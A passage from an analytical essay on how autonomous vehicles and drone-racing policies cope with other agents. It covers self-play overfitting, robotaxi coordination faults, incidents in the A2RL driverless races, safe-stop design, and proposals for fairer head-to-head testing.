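They conclude that self-play policies overfit, becoming too specialised in dealing with their training opponents. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The self-play planner lost 38% of its score when the traffic changed from self-play cars to replayed humans, but the rule-based planner, which had no training opponents to overfit to, lost 41%. Replayed cars are harder for most planners because they follow their recorded paths whatever anyone else does. Stronger evidence is that the imitating planner was the only one of the three whose best score came among the replayed humans.

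Self-play may also be unnecessary for some purposes. *DriveZero* (2026) compares training a single car among recorded and rule-based traffic with training up to ten more cars that share its policy. Self-play gave no consistent advantage, even with twice as many training updates.

### Drones that race to win

Racing should suit self-play better than road driving does, because the drivers mostly want to beat each other. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two drone policies against each other, rewarding them mainly for winning. The two were not strictly copies, because each had its own network, but each learned only from racing the other. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first, with small penalties for crashing and for violent manoeuvres. On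 a track with six gate passes per lap, a drone that led throughout would earn 110 points a lap before penalties, and its rival 30.

The policy learned to fly fast, overtake and block, although the reward included nothing for any of these. In one race between real drones, the leader flew wide as it entered a gate, which forced its rival outwards into the frame. The policy also learned to be more careful when it no longer needed to hurry. In simulation, it reached 9.9 m/s against an active opponent but only 8.7 m/s after the opponent had crashed.

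The competitive policy won 91% of simulated races on average against three other kinds of trained policy. The usual approach rewards a drone for getting closer to the next gate. A policy trained alone in this way never completed the required three laps when the track had obstacles, because avoiding them meant first moving away from the gate. The competitive policy also transferred better to real 32-gram drones. Its average speed dropped by 0.43 m/s between simulation and reality, compared with 0.76 m/s for the policy trained alone, and it crashed less often.

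The competitive policy had more trouble with unfamiliar opponents. One rival coped badly with real flight and consistently lost to the others. The competitive policy raced it three times and crashed every time, twice while clearly ahead. Pasumarti and colleagues explain that the rival's odd behaviour put their policy in situations it had not met in training. A few races can't give a reliable failure rate, but they show that a weak opponent can be more dangerous than a strong one if it behaves strangely. All the opponents came from the same laboratory and simulator, and each drone received the other's position from cameras around the room, so rivals from elsewhere could well cause more trouble.

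### When robotaxis meet

On public roads, robotaxis already meet cars from their own fleet and from rival ones. Waymo, the largest American operator, was expanding in 15 US cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). If robotaxis make up 1% of the cars on a road and mix at random, one meeting in 10,000 is between two robotaxis, rising to one in 100 if they make up 10%. In practice they meet more often, because they gather at depots and busy pick-up points.

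When two autonomous cars get into trouble, the cause is probably an ordinary software fault if the same thing would have happened with a careful human driving one of them. In a coordination fault, each car does something reasonable by itself, but the two actions are incompatible.

In August 2024, Waymo cars kept San Francisco residents awake by honking at one another at night as they manoeuvred in a parking lot. Waymo explained that it had recently programmed the cars to honk when another vehicle reversed too close, and had not expected this to happen so often in its own lots. It then changed the software. The rule was sensible for the encounters with human drivers it was written for, but it caused a coordination fault when the lot was full of copies of the same car. This is the reverse of the self-play trap, and it suggests that developers need to test with copies as well as with strangers.

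*Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that in November 2026, in Austin, Texas, a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and left one of Tesla's driverless Cybercabs stuck between it and another Waymo. The turn was a software fault, since it would have blocked a human driver too. The standoff looks more like a coordination fault, because human drivers would probably have waved or reversed until someone could get out.

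Other cases are harder to classify, or don't belong in either group. Motor1's *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'* describes a woman who waited 50 minutes behind two Waymos at a junction before calling the police. The cars might have been waiting for each other, or they might equally have had the same fault, and someone behind them couldn't tell which. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* describes a crash in Phoenix on 16 November 2026, in which a speeding car hit one Waymo and pushed it into the other. A simple count of collisions between robotaxis would include that crash, although neither robotaxi seems to have done anything wrong.

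News outlets favour odd events, so these stories can't show how common coordination faults are. They show that such faults happen outside simulators, so far mostly as noise and blocked roads. Companies can fix some of them quickly, as Waymo did with the honking, but Hawkins (2026) notes in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* that some of the company's problems have persisted after a software fix.

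### What helps with strangers?

**Varied partners.** Apple's random weights give the copies different priorities, which the benchmark results suggest is helpful, but not necessarily different conventions. The Tartu agents also had random weights and still settled on a way of crossing junctions that ignored the road markings. *SHRED* (2026) goes further by giving cars, cyclists and pedestrians different ways of moving as well as separate rewards, though they still learn together. Variety also can't protect a car from everything another driver does. In the Tartu training, a driver's caution made little difference when the other vehicle had almost no penalty for crashing. Such vehicles were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of pairs would include one by chance.

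**Populations of agents.** Hu and colleagues trained a group of different programs together in Hanabi but did not get good cross-play. A group that learns together can develop a private code, just as a pair can. Sony had more success training GT Sophy against a mixture of opponents, perhaps because Sony chose agents for good behaviour and included drivers that were not learning.

**Human driving data.** This has the best evidence so far. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first train a small policy τ to imitate recorded drivers. They then train the real policy π by self-play, with an added penalty for differing from τ:

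total loss = self-play loss + λ × D(τ‖π)

Here D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two policies' action probabilities are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that in the passing example people keep right 98% of the time. A policy that keeps left 90% of the time has a divergence of about 2.2, while one that keeps right 90% of the time has a divergence of about 0.05. Both conventions work equally well in self-play, so even a weak penalty can decide between them, which may be why so little data is enough.

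With 30 minutes of human driving, at-fault collisions with replayed human drivers fell from 2.1% of test scenarios to 0.7%. Using 30 hours did not lower the rate further. The cars also left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenarios instead of 0.6%, so the share of successful drives hardly changed (96.8% against 96.7%). The benefit is therefore limited to interactions with other drivers, which the method is meant to improve. But the replayed drivers could not react, so the test does not show how people would respond to the car. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a similar approach with a much larger imitation model.

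Human driving data from one place may not be enough for another. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a policy by self-play on a map of the new city. A map shows the lanes and junctions, but not whether local drivers usually let a merging car in.

**Shared standards.** A standard would settle the convention before training starts. Prignoli and colleagues' racing simulations, described earlier, showed how much it helps when a car can count on its rival to follow a rule. The Tartu junctions show that putting the rule on the map is not enough, because the reward must also make following it worthwhile. That can be difficult, and Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way for a program to determine whether a car gave way at a line.

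Robotaxi companies could agree on what to do in cases that traffic law leaves open, such as which car reverses when two meet in a blocked street. They could also test for private conventions before their cars meet on the road, by exchanging sealed versions of their driving software and running them together in simulation. As an easier first step, a single company can train its own program twice from different random starting points and run the two versions together. Hu and colleagues regard this as a minimum test, since programs that fail to coordinate with another run of the same method are unlikely to coordinate with anyone else.

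## What happened when full-size driverless cars raced each other?

Driverless racing series already run a kind of cross-play test with real cars, because each car runs a different team's software. This is hard to prepare for. Before the first A2RL event in 2024, TUM simulated races between several copies of its own software with different settings. Hoffmann and colleagues later warned that this risked overfitting, since the copies still behaved alike in many ways whatever their settings. They suggested that teams share a simulator.

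Most research on autonomous racing is never tested on a full-size car. Sagmeister, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving*, cite a review of 111 publications on planning and control for racing. The work in 44% of them had run as part of complete driving software, and in only 15% on a full-size vehicle. The few races that have taken place are therefore important evidence, although the accounts of them are patchy.

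### Roborace and the Indy Autonomous Challenge

Roborace, which TUM joined in 2018, aimed to race cars running different teams' software against each other, but much of the work still went into driving alone. One of the Roborace systems that Betz and colleagues survey had a planner meant for traffic, while another focused on following a racing line planned in advance. During a test at Modena in May 2019, a minor change in outside conditions caused TUM's car to crash into a barrier at speed, even though its software had been tested extensively.

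The Indy Autonomous Challenge began at Indianapolis in 2021, and TUM won. According to Unimore (2024), the Italian team had the best times there but lost the prize on the last lap because someone had miscoded the number of laps, an error the team calls the "million dollar bug".

The series then introduced two-car passing contests in January 2022, with the attacker and defender roles described earlier, and still used that format in 2026. *TUM autonomous motorsport* (2022) concludes that the series' rules and choice of tracks led teams to build robust, general software much like that of road cars. It also lists handling uncertainty throughout the software as unfinished work.

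A2RL removed most of the restrictions in those contests. Its cars have no assigned lanes. They also race on a road course, which Hoffmann and colleagues point out involves harder braking, sharp turns in alternating directions and bigger speed differences between cars. A car therefore has to detect its rivals earlier and respond faster than on an oval.

### 2024: four cars and a yellow flag

The first A2RL final took place at Yas Marina in April 2024, with cars from PoliMOVE, Unimore, TUM and Constructor. Hoffmann and colleagues report seven laps of free racing after a rolling start. Smithsonian magazine's *World’s First Race of A.I.-Driven Cars Was Filled With Spins* reports eight laps of a 3.3-mile circuit in about an hour. At that average of about 26 mph, the cars must have spent much of the hour stopped or moving slowly.

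In the main stoppage, one car spun on the first lap under a green flag and the other three ground to a halt behind it, according to Motor Sport Magazine's *A2RL*. SPORTbible, a less authoritative outlet, reports that PoliMOVE was leading when it locked up and spun on lap four, and that Unimore got past and then almost stopped. It also reports that the two cars behind halted because they would not pass PoliMOVE's car under the yellow flag. The lap numbers could both be right if the first three laps were not under a green flag, but the two accounts disagree about whether Unimore stopped behind the spun car or beyond it.

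SPORTbible's explanation fits how TUM's software works. The car must always obey race control, and its settings for a flag can include a following distance and a ban on overtaking. If overtaking is banned and the car ahead is stationary, the car can keep its following distance only by stopping. A human driver would go round, because people don't count passing a stranded car as overtaking.

The cars therefore probably halted because passing was forbidden, not because of a fault in their sensors or planners. The evidence is only one news report and the design of one team's software, as Hoffmann and colleagues don't discuss the stoppage. They do mention having to adjust quickly to changes in the race format, and give the response to flags as an example, so the software that handles flags may have had little testing.

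An exception for stranded cars would need to define "stranded" precisely, for example as having been below 5 m/s for three seconds. But a car that has spun may restart just as others come alongside, so the rule would also need to set a maximum passing speed and a minimum gap.

Unimore then led until the last lap. Marko Bertogna, who heads the team, says that an electronic problem "blinded the car for a few moments" and that the car then set its target speed to zero. This was a safe stop, in which a driverless car automatically slows to a halt after detecting a fault in itself. TUM passed Unimore and won.

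TUM presents this mainly as an overtake. Hoffmann and colleagues describe their software choosing the inside line into turn 5, and TUM announced the world's first autonomous overtaking manoeuvre on a Formula 1 track. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, TUM got past when Unimore's car slowed to a stop. Both descriptions can be true, because the planner still had to find a way round the other car, but passing a car that is shutting down is much easier than passing one that is racing.

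TUM started third, and the two cars ahead of it were apparently the one that spun and the one that stopped. TUM's speed also mattered. Hoffmann and colleagues credit the car's map of grip around the track and its model of tyre temperature, which let it drive faster than its rivals on cold tyres and close the gap. Without that speed, TUM might have been too far back to benefit from the spin and the stop.

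The finishing order is unclear. Unimore says it came third, but ASPIRE (2024), the league's organiser, lists it last, behind Constructor and PoliMOVE. According to a sponsored Autosport article, *A2RL Season 2 Finals show a lot can happen in a short*, only one car crossed the line. If so, the lower places depended on how officials ranked the cars that did not finish.

### 2025: a pass at speed

The next final, at Yas Marina in November 2025, had six cars and 20 laps. TUM started from pole position, but Unimore soon overtook it. Markus Lienkamp, whom Autosport identifies as TUM's team principal, had expected the pass on lap 2. Speed on cold tyres had helped TUM in 2024, but Unimore was now faster on them, and TUM had chosen to be "a bit safer".

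This pass is better evidence of racing ability than the one that decided the 2024 final, because the car being passed was working normally. Autosport describes the two cars fighting at more than 200 km/h. Bertogna called the overtake professional, but he is not a neutral judge because he heads the team that won that fight.

Unimore was still leading when Constructor's car, running at the back, faltered mid-corner and stopped. Unimore tried to avoid it but clipped it and slid off the track with a damaged front end. After a full-course yellow flag, TUM led to the finish. Dubai Eye 103.8's *Abu Dhabi hosts world’s first six-car autonomous Grand Final* lists TII Racing second and PoliMOVE third. Kinetiz spun, but Autosport reports that four cars crossed the line.

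The cause of Constructor's halt does not seem to have been published. It could have been a safe stop, a mechanical failure or a planning error, and each would need a different fix.

Lienkamp says in the university's own announcement, TUM (2025), that the victory demonstrated "strategic racing intelligence". The race is weak evidence for this, because TUM lost the lead on the track and regained it only when Unimore crashed. Lienkamp told Autosport that TUM had expected to catch up as its tyres warmed, but the accident ended the contest before this could be tested.

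### Imola, September 2026

The league held its first race outside Abu Dhabi at Imola in Italy on 5 September 2026, over 12 laps. Awan (2026), in *A2RL holds Europe’s first multi-car autonomous race at Imola*, reports that the five teams had nine days of testing there, some of it in rain and hail.

TUM had a technical issue on the formation lap and returned to the pit lane before the rolling start. Unimore led from pole and set the fastest lap, with PoliMOVE close behind, until another technical issue stopped Unimore's car. PoliMOVE ran into the back of it, and both were out. Unimore had now lost three finals in a row after leading.

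Kinetiz started fourth and won. *Singapore team wins world's first multi-car autonomous race in Europe* (NTU Singapore, 2026), published by one of the winning team's partners, reports that Kinetiz beat Constructor by 10.963 seconds. Although no other car finished, *UAE team Kinetiz triumphs as driverless racing series A2RL makes Imola debut* (Al Zaabi, 2026) lists PoliMOVE third and Unimore fourth.

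Awan's report, which follows the organiser's version, doesn't explain either technical issue. *Corrida autónoma A2RL em Imola termina com apenas 2 carros* (Martins, 2026), a post on a Portuguese motoring blog, gives more detail. It says that TUM's car had a mechanical failure in a rear brake. Unimore's car lost its lidar (laser scanner) and radar data near Rivazza, a difficult sequence of corners, and could no longer work out its position precisely. It began a safe stop, braking at about 1 g (9.8 m/s²). PoliMOVE's car detected it and started evasive action, but was only 1.5 seconds behind.

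Martins names no source for this explanation, and neither Unimore nor PoliMOVE seems to have published an account. It is unconfirmed but plausible, partly because it closely resembles what Unimore said about 2024. Awan also puts PoliMOVE within a second of Unimore, while Martins gives the gap as 1.5 seconds. Both could be right, since the gap may have varied around the lap.

### Did PoliMOVE have room to stop?

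The safe-distance formula from the car-following rules gives a rough answer. The speeds and braking limits at the moment of the fault are not public, so most of the inputs here are assumptions. Both cars are doing 40 m/s, and the follower takes 0.3 seconds to react. The leader brakes at 9.8 m/s², but the follower is using most of its grip to corner and can brake at only 6 m/s². It needs a gap of

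d = 40 × 0.3 + 40²/(2 × 6) − 40²/(2 × 9.8) = 12 + 133 − 82 ≈ 64 metres

At 40 m/s, a gap of 1.5 seconds is 60 metres. That is 4 metres too short for the follower to stop in time, so it hits the stationary leader at about 7 m/s. With a gap of one second, or 40 metres, it hits at about 17 m/s.

The result depends heavily on the follower's braking:

| Follower's braking | Gap needed | Is 60 m enough? | Is 40 m enough? |
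|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² throughout | 64 m | no | no |
| 7.5 m/s² throughout | 37 m | yes | yes |
| 9.8 m/s² throughout, the same as the leader | 12 m | yes | yes |
| 6 m/s² at first, rising as the car slows | about 3 m | yes | yes |

The last row is for the cornering car from earlier, which has 20 m/s² of total grip and stays on a bend with a radius of 84 metres. Slowing down leaves more grip for braking, so the car can brake harder than the leader after losing less than 2 m/s. This calculation ignores the downforce the car loses as it slows, so a real car would need somewhat more room.

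Martins concludes that PoliMOVE's car had neither the time nor the space to avoid the collision. The calculation shows only that this is possible. With the braking in the last row and a 60-metre gap, the car could have waited about 2.2 seconds before braking and still stopped in time.

Something must therefore have delayed or weakened its braking. The car may have used its spare grip to steer round the obstacle instead of slowing down. Cold tyres or dust outside the racing line could have reduced the total grip. The software might also have taken too long to recognise the stop, because a car stopping at 1 g before a corner at first looks like one braking for the corner. Anyone with PoliMOVE's logs could check which of these happened.

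### Three ways to stop

A safe stop is a sensible response to a fault when a car is alone. Hoffmann and colleagues describe how TUM's software decides on one. Each part of the software reports its condition as "OK", "warning", "error" or "stale", and a separate watchdog program checks that the reports keep arriving. Depending on which part has failed and how badly, the car responds in one of three ways:

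1. **Safe Stop.** The car slows to a halt while the planner keeps updating its path.
2. **Emergency Stop.** The car switches to the last safe emergency path and stops as fast as possible. The planner calculates an emergency path alongside the normal one, so that it is ready if needed.
3. **Hard Emergency.** If the car can no longer drive itself safely, it applies all the brakes and points the steering straight ahead.

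Each level needs less working software than the one before it but is more dangerous in traffic. In a Safe Stop, the car can still steer round rivals if it can detect them. In an Emergency Stop, it follows a path the planner calculated before the fault, and other cars may have moved into that path since.

In a Hard Emergency, the car does not steer at all. If this happens on a bend with a radius of 100 metres, the car will be about 2 metres outside its original curve after 20 metres, and nearly 8 metres outside it after 40. A rival trying to pass on the outside could be in its way. On an empty track with plenty of run-off, the car might stop harmlessly in the gravel.

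Sagmeister and colleagues say that emergency braking is not always safe at racing speeds. Teams also have to decide when a car should keep going with reduced performance. Unimore's car in 2024 was blind for only a few moments, but stopping lost it the race. At 50 m/s, a car travels 25 metres in the half second it waits for its data to return. TUM's planner plans four seconds ahead, so a car with a similar planner could follow a recent path while it waits. This is risky if another car is close. Sagmeister and colleagues also say that most research algorithms have never been tested with degraded or missing inputs.

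### Why a stop is worse in traffic

The car behind may predict the stop badly. TUM's 2024 forecasts use a fixed speed ratio, so if a stopping car has slowed to 20 m/s where the normal speed is 40 m/s, they predict that it will travel another 80 metres in the next four seconds. If it is braking at 9.8 m/s², it will stop after about 20 metres. The forecast becomes more accurate as the car slows further, but the gap has already shrunk by the time of each correction.

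Braking gently would make a collision less likely, but it would also make the leader more likely to leave the track. If the leader slowed at 3 m/s² instead of 9.8, even the follower that could brake at only 6 m/s² would lose just 0.3 metres of gap. But the leader would then take 13 seconds and 267 metres to stop, and it may be stopping because it has lost track of its position. If its estimate of its direction is wrong by one degree, it drifts 1.4 metres sideways over the 82 metres of the hard stop, and 4.7 metres over the gentle one.

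One way out of this conflict is to make cars lose track of their position less often. At Yas Marina, TUM's car lost satellite positioning on several parts of the track, so it also located itself by matching its lidar and radar readings to a stored map. Hoffmann and colleagues found these methods about as accurate as corrected satellite positioning, and say the backups let the team complete test runs that a fault would otherwise have ended.

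Backups help much less if one fault can disable them together. Suppose, using invented figures, that lidar and radar each fail in one race in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail in one race in 10,000. If they also share a power supply that fails in one race in 1,000, the power supply causes ten times as many double failures as coincidence does. If Martins is right that Unimore lost both at once, a shared component is an obvious possible cause.

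A stop is also more likely when more cars race. Of the 14 cars that started the three finals, three stopped because of a fault or for no published reason: Unimore's in 2024 and 2026, and Constructor's in 2025. At that rate, about one in five, the chance that at least one car stops is 59% in a four-car race (1 − 0.8⁴), 74% with six cars and 89% with ten. Three races are too few for a reliable rate, but until the cars become more dependable, every team should expect to meet a stopped rival.

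This also limits what the finals can show about coordination. None of the three had a well-documented crash between two working cars competing for a corner, like the one between TUM and its rival in the 2024 attack-and-defend event. The crashes in 2025 and 2026 both involved a car that had stopped or was stopping. They tested whether the other car could handle a sudden obstacle, an important part of racing but a different problem from deciding who gives way.

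### Warning the other cars

A car could send an automatic warning as soon as it begins a safe stop, before other cars could detect the stop themselves. In the Imola example, cutting the follower's reaction time from 0.3 to 0.05 seconds reduces the gap it needs from 64 metres to 54. That would prevent the collision with a 1.5-second gap but not with a one-second gap. The benefit could be larger in practice, because the warning would also distinguish a safe stop from braking for the corner.

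Rivals have reasons to lie about where they are going, but they would have less reason to fake a fault if the rules required any car that sends a fault warning to stop. Race control could relay the warning, since it can already send each car a flag that the software must respond to. The response would need more thought than in 2024, when a flag was likely to leave healthy cars waiting behind a stranded one. Cars would have to slow down but still be allowed to pass the stranded car.

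The league could instead require longer gaps. The 64 metres in the example is a 1.6-second gap at 40 m/s. Keeping that distance everywhere would make slipstreaming and most overtaking impossible, so a longer gap makes more sense as a temporary rule, for instance in blind corners or after a car reports a warning.

The 2026 season was due to end at Yas Marina, according to NTU Singapore, but no date or result for that race seems to have appeared by early December. Martins suggests that the next race could have more cars, less testing time or limits on satellite positioning. Limiting satellite positioning would make the cars depend even more on lidar and radar, whose loss reportedly stopped Unimore at Imola.

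## What does a race measure that a lap time does not?

The car with the fastest solo qualifying lap did not win any of the three A2RL finals. In 2024, the fastest four of the eight teams reached the final, according to RacingNews365, and TUM won from third on the grid. In 2025, qualifying had two stages, which A2RL (2025) describes as a test of pace alone followed by three-car heats. Unimore was fastest in the first stage, but TUM overtook it in a heat, took pole position and won the final.

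The gap was widest at Imola. NTU Singapore gives Unimore's pole lap as 1 minute 37.314 seconds and puts Kinetiz, the eventual winner, 2.936 seconds behind in fourth. If both cars had repeated those times on all 12 laps of the race, Kinetiz would have lost by about 35 seconds.

| Final | Fastest alone in qualifying | Fastest lap of the race | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yas Marina 2024 | PoliMOVE | Unimore, by its own account | TUM, third on the grid |
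| Yas Marina 2025 | Unimore | disputed | TUM, first on the grid |
| Imola 2026 | Unimore | Unimore | Kinetiz, fourth on the grid |

Some reports suggest that Unimore set the fastest race lap in all three finals, but this is uncertain for 2025. Unimore (2024) claims the fastest lap of the first final, and Awan credits it with the fastest at Imola, about 1 minute 40 seconds. Wilde (2025), in *Year 2 for the A2RL brings the wow factor to autonomous racing*, also credits Unimore for 2025. But *Triumph in Abu Dhabi*, from TUM's robotics institute MIRMI, gives TUM's best lap in that final as 58.1 seconds, quicker than the 58.87 seconds that A2RL had announced as Unimore's qualifying record. According to The Race's *Everything we learned from A2RL's 2025 Abu Dhabi return*, TUM set its best lap on the last lap of the race, long after Unimore was out of the race.

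A car's lap time also depends on whether it is qualifying or racing. Unimore's fastest race lap at Imola was almost three seconds slower than its pole lap, and about as fast as Kinetiz's qualifying lap. The two cars may therefore have been much closer in race pace than in qualifying pace.

### How much was luck?

Speed clearly helped, because Unimore led all three finals. But only seven of the 14 cars that started them crossed the finish line, and at that rate a slow car can win by surviving. Suppose that breakdowns and crashes strike each car independently, and that the cars still running always finish in order of speed. The chance of winning then depends heavily on how reliable the cars are:

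| Car | If each car finishes half its races | If each car finishes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 50% | 90% |
| Second fastest | 25% | 9% |
| Third fastest | 12.5% | 0.9% |
| Fourth fastest | 6.25% | 0.09% |

Real failures are not independent. At Imola, Unimore's stop also put PoliMOVE out, which makes a win from fourth more likely than the table suggests. Kinetiz seems to have gained all three places because other cars dropped out, since TUM withdrew before the start and the two leaders went out together. Kinetiz still had to keep its own car running for 12 laps, which three faster teams failed to do. Mustafa Alp, whose company works on Kinetiz's software, told NTU Singapore that the next target was "becoming the fastest as well".

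Unimore's record is harder to explain by bad luck alone. A car that finishes half its races has a one in eight chance of missing three finishes in a row, but for a car that finishes 80% of them, the chance is less than 1%. Two of Unimore's three losses began with a fault in its own car. All the teams use the same model of car, but parts can still fail, so a team may lose because of a bad component or because its software handled the failure badly.

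It is disputed whether Unimore's car could have avoided hitting Constructor's car while lapping it in 2025. Unimore's Marko Bertogna told Wilde that even a human racing driver could not have avoided the crash. TUM MIRMI says that TUM's car, only a few metres behind, slipped past on the inside. The Race reports that Constructor's car moved to the outside of the corner and Unimore's did too, so choosing the other side might have been enough to avoid the crash. But TUM's car had a little more time and a different angle, and both teams have an interest in how people see the crash. Replaying the same approach a few hundred times in simulation, with each team's software in Unimore's place, would show how often each one avoids a collision.

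Three finals are also too few to show that speed and results are unrelated. If officials had drawn the winners by lot, the fastest qualifier would have had a 50% chance of winning none of the three (3/4 × 5/6 × 4/5). The finalists had also qualified on speed, which narrows the differences in speed between them.

### Measuring the rest

A solo lap requires a car to find its position, plan a path and stay within the grip limit. It leaves out most of what the earlier sections described. GT Sophy beat its human opponents in all three time trials in July 2021 and lost the team race the same day. Each missing ability can have its own measurement:

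| What a race tests | A quantity to record |
|---|---|
| Detecting rivals | distance at which the car first detects and keeps track of another car |
| Predicting rivals | average error, in metres, of forecasts one, two and four seconds ahead |
| Choosing when to pass | passes attempted per lap spent close behind a slower car, and the share completed |
| Driving off the racing line | time lost compared with the best possible speed on the same path |
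| Keeping clear of others | at-fault contacts per overtaking attempt |
| Keeping rules | breaches per hour, and seconds taken to obey a flag |
| Surviving others' faults | share of staged breakdowns ahead that the car gets past without contact |
| Facing unfamiliar software | fall in these scores between known and unknown rivals |

Several of these measures are misleading alone. A car that never tries to pass has no contacts while overtaking, so the contact rate means little without the number of attempts. A clean record over few attempts is also weak evidence of a low contact rate. If a car makes 40 attempts with no at-fault contact, its true rate of at-fault contact could still be as high as about 7%, at the 95% confidence level.

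The 2025 final shows why the timing of a pass should be measured separately. TUM MIRMI says that TUM's car closed to within 30 metres of Unimore and tried to pass several times over the following laps. The researchers were waiting for the perfect moment, which the institute says the software does not yet identify flawlessly. Lap times would show that the two cars were similarly fast, but not whether TUM's car had missed a chance to pass or never had one.

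Finishing positions may not show how a pass happened. A press release from A2RL (2025) calls TUM's pass on Unimore in qualifying "spectacular". In the same release, Unimore's co-lead, Ayoub Raji, says his team's car used the kerbs to avoid a collision during the pass. If Raji is right, TUM took pole partly because Unimore's car made room, which a record of near misses would have shown.

A race against a human can also be mostly a test of pace. In 2025, the former Formula 1 driver Daniil Kvyat started ten seconds behind TUM's car and had ten laps to catch it. His best lap was 57.57 seconds, against 59.15 for TUM's car. At that difference, 1.58 seconds a lap, he would need just over six laps to catch up. Autosport reports that Kvyat closed the gap early and then stayed a short distance behind to the finish. It is hard to tell from the published times whether TUM's car could have defended its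 place, or whether Kvyat tried to take it.

### When there is no single best car

Lap times always rank cars in a single order. If A is faster than B and B is faster than C, A must be faster than C. In head-to-head races, A can beat B and B can beat C, yet C can still beat A, because a car's result can depend on its opponent's weaknesses.

In a hypothetical example, car A is the fastest but gives way when a rival dives to the inside. Car B is slower and passes only by diving to the inside. Car C is the slowest and always protects the inside. B beats A because A gives way. C beats B because C blocks the only pass B attempts. A beats C by using its extra speed to go round the outside.

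No single rating can describe these results. A rating system such as Elo, used in chess, gives each player a number r and predicts that the player with the higher number will usually win. The cars' ratings would have to satisfy r_B > r_A, r_C > r_B and r_A > r_C, which cannot all be true. The cars' places in a league would depend on which other cars entered. If most of the field drove like B, C would do best, although it is the slowest.

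A knockout competition would hide the cycle. With three cars, one goes straight to the final while the other two race for the remaining place. If the favourite wins every race, whichever car skips the first round becomes champion. Organisers should therefore publish the result for every pair as well as a championship table.

An apparent cycle can also arise by chance. If three equally good cars race each other once per pair, two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles, so a cycle would appear a quarter of the time. There have been far too few A2RL finals to show whether real racing software forms cycles.

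### Two hundred races

Suppose one car truly wins 60% of its races against another. The number of races needed to tell this from an even contest is roughly

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference between equal cars to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the real difference. Over 200 races, two equal cars would win about 100 each, and a car would need at least 115 wins to count as better. A car with a true win rate of 60% would average 120 wins, so it would usually reach that threshold.

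The number of races needed to show that one car is better rises quickly as the cars become more evenly matched. Detecting a 70% win rate takes about 47 races, while detecting 55% takes about 780. Winning three races out of three is not enough evidence, because one of two equal cars would do that a quarter of the time. A car would need six straight wins to bring that chance below 5%.

At two real races a year, 200 races would take a century. In simulation, six teams make 15 pairs, so 200 races per pair would be 3,000 races. At about 20 minutes each, the time 12 laps of Imola take at race pace, they would take about 1,000 hours. An A2RL executive quoted by Awan says the teams did more than 5,000 hours of simulated testing and racing in 2025, so the comparison is feasible.

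Running more simulated races reduces only the random error. If the simulator gives cold tyres too much grip, 3,000 races will give a precise estimate of how the cars race with that extra grip. The races also have to differ. A simulator that starts two unchanging programs from the same state may repeat the same race 200 times, which amounts to one result. Varying the starting gap, tyre temperature and sensor noise avoids this.

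### The tests that exist

From the late 2000s, driving programs competed in championships on The Open Racing Car Simulator (TORCS), an open-source game. In the 2009 format, each program first drove alone, and the eight that covered the most distance raced together. They ran eight races on each track, rotating the starting order so that no program always started in front. First place earned 10 points and eighth earned 1, with two extra points for the fastest lap and two for the least damage. The damage bonus rewarded avoiding collisions, but a car could lose it because another car hit it.

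RoboRacer, formerly called F1TENTH, uses real cars at one-tenth scale. Teams typically set times alone, and these times determine their places in a knockout of two-car races. In those races, each car must detect a real rival with its own sensors. But each pair races only a few times, and the overall winner can depend on the draw.

A2RL (2025) describes its simulator series, the Sim Sprint, as "a virtual test space under race conditions". The 2025 season had four races, with 25 points for a win and 8 for sixth place. Kinetiz won the title with 78 points to TUM's 74. TUM won the first race, on a virtual Yas Marina, and Kinetiz came fifth. Kinetiz won the fourth race, on the same circuit, and TUM came fourth. The teams could change their software between races, so the results don't separate progress from chance. The season did not predict the real final well, as TII Racing came fifth in the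 simulator and second on the track.

Scenario testing puts a car straight into a chosen situation instead of waiting for it to arise in a race. Lambertini, Pini and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting for an Autonomous Racing*, describe the system that Unimore uses. It works as follows:

1. An engineer writes one file with the car's starting position, speed and settings, and another with commands to send at particular points on particular laps.
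2. The program starts the full racing software in a detailed simulation of the car. The part that estimates the car's position takes about a second to start, so for the first three seconds the simulator supplies the true position.
3. A separate module can delay a message, stop it, add an error or random noise, or repeat an old value. It can do this at a chosen point on the track.
4. When the scenario ends or the software reports an error, another program processes the logs, runs a list of tests and produces a report.

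The simulator runs at up to three times real-time speed on a workstation. It could freeze a car's position estimate for half a second in the middle of a corner, a fault close to the one Unimore reported in 2024. It does not yet reproduce lidar or camera data, so it can test how the car plans around a rival but not whether those sensors would have detected the rival. The team also chooses its own scenarios, so it is likely to miss the ones it has not thought of.

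### A better test

A sound design would combine the rotated grid from TORCS with Unimore's fault injection and no longer let the teams choose their opponents.

**Sealed software.** Each team hands a finished version to a neutral organiser and cannot change it during the test.

Every race is run twice from the same conditions, with the cars' grid positions swapped, so that neither car benefits from starting in front more often. Suppose the car that starts in front wins 65% of races between equal cars. Without the swap, a car that started in front in 150 of 200 races would win about 115 of the 200, just enough to look better than its equal.

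Some rivals should be programs that no team has practised against. These should include slow and erratic programs, because the drone that caused the most trouble in the self-play experiments was a weak one.

Every car faces the same list of injected faults, such as a rival 1.5 seconds ahead braking to a stop at 1 g, or half a second without lidar. The organiser scores these runs separately from ordinary races so that no team gains or loses places because a fault happened to affect one car and not another.

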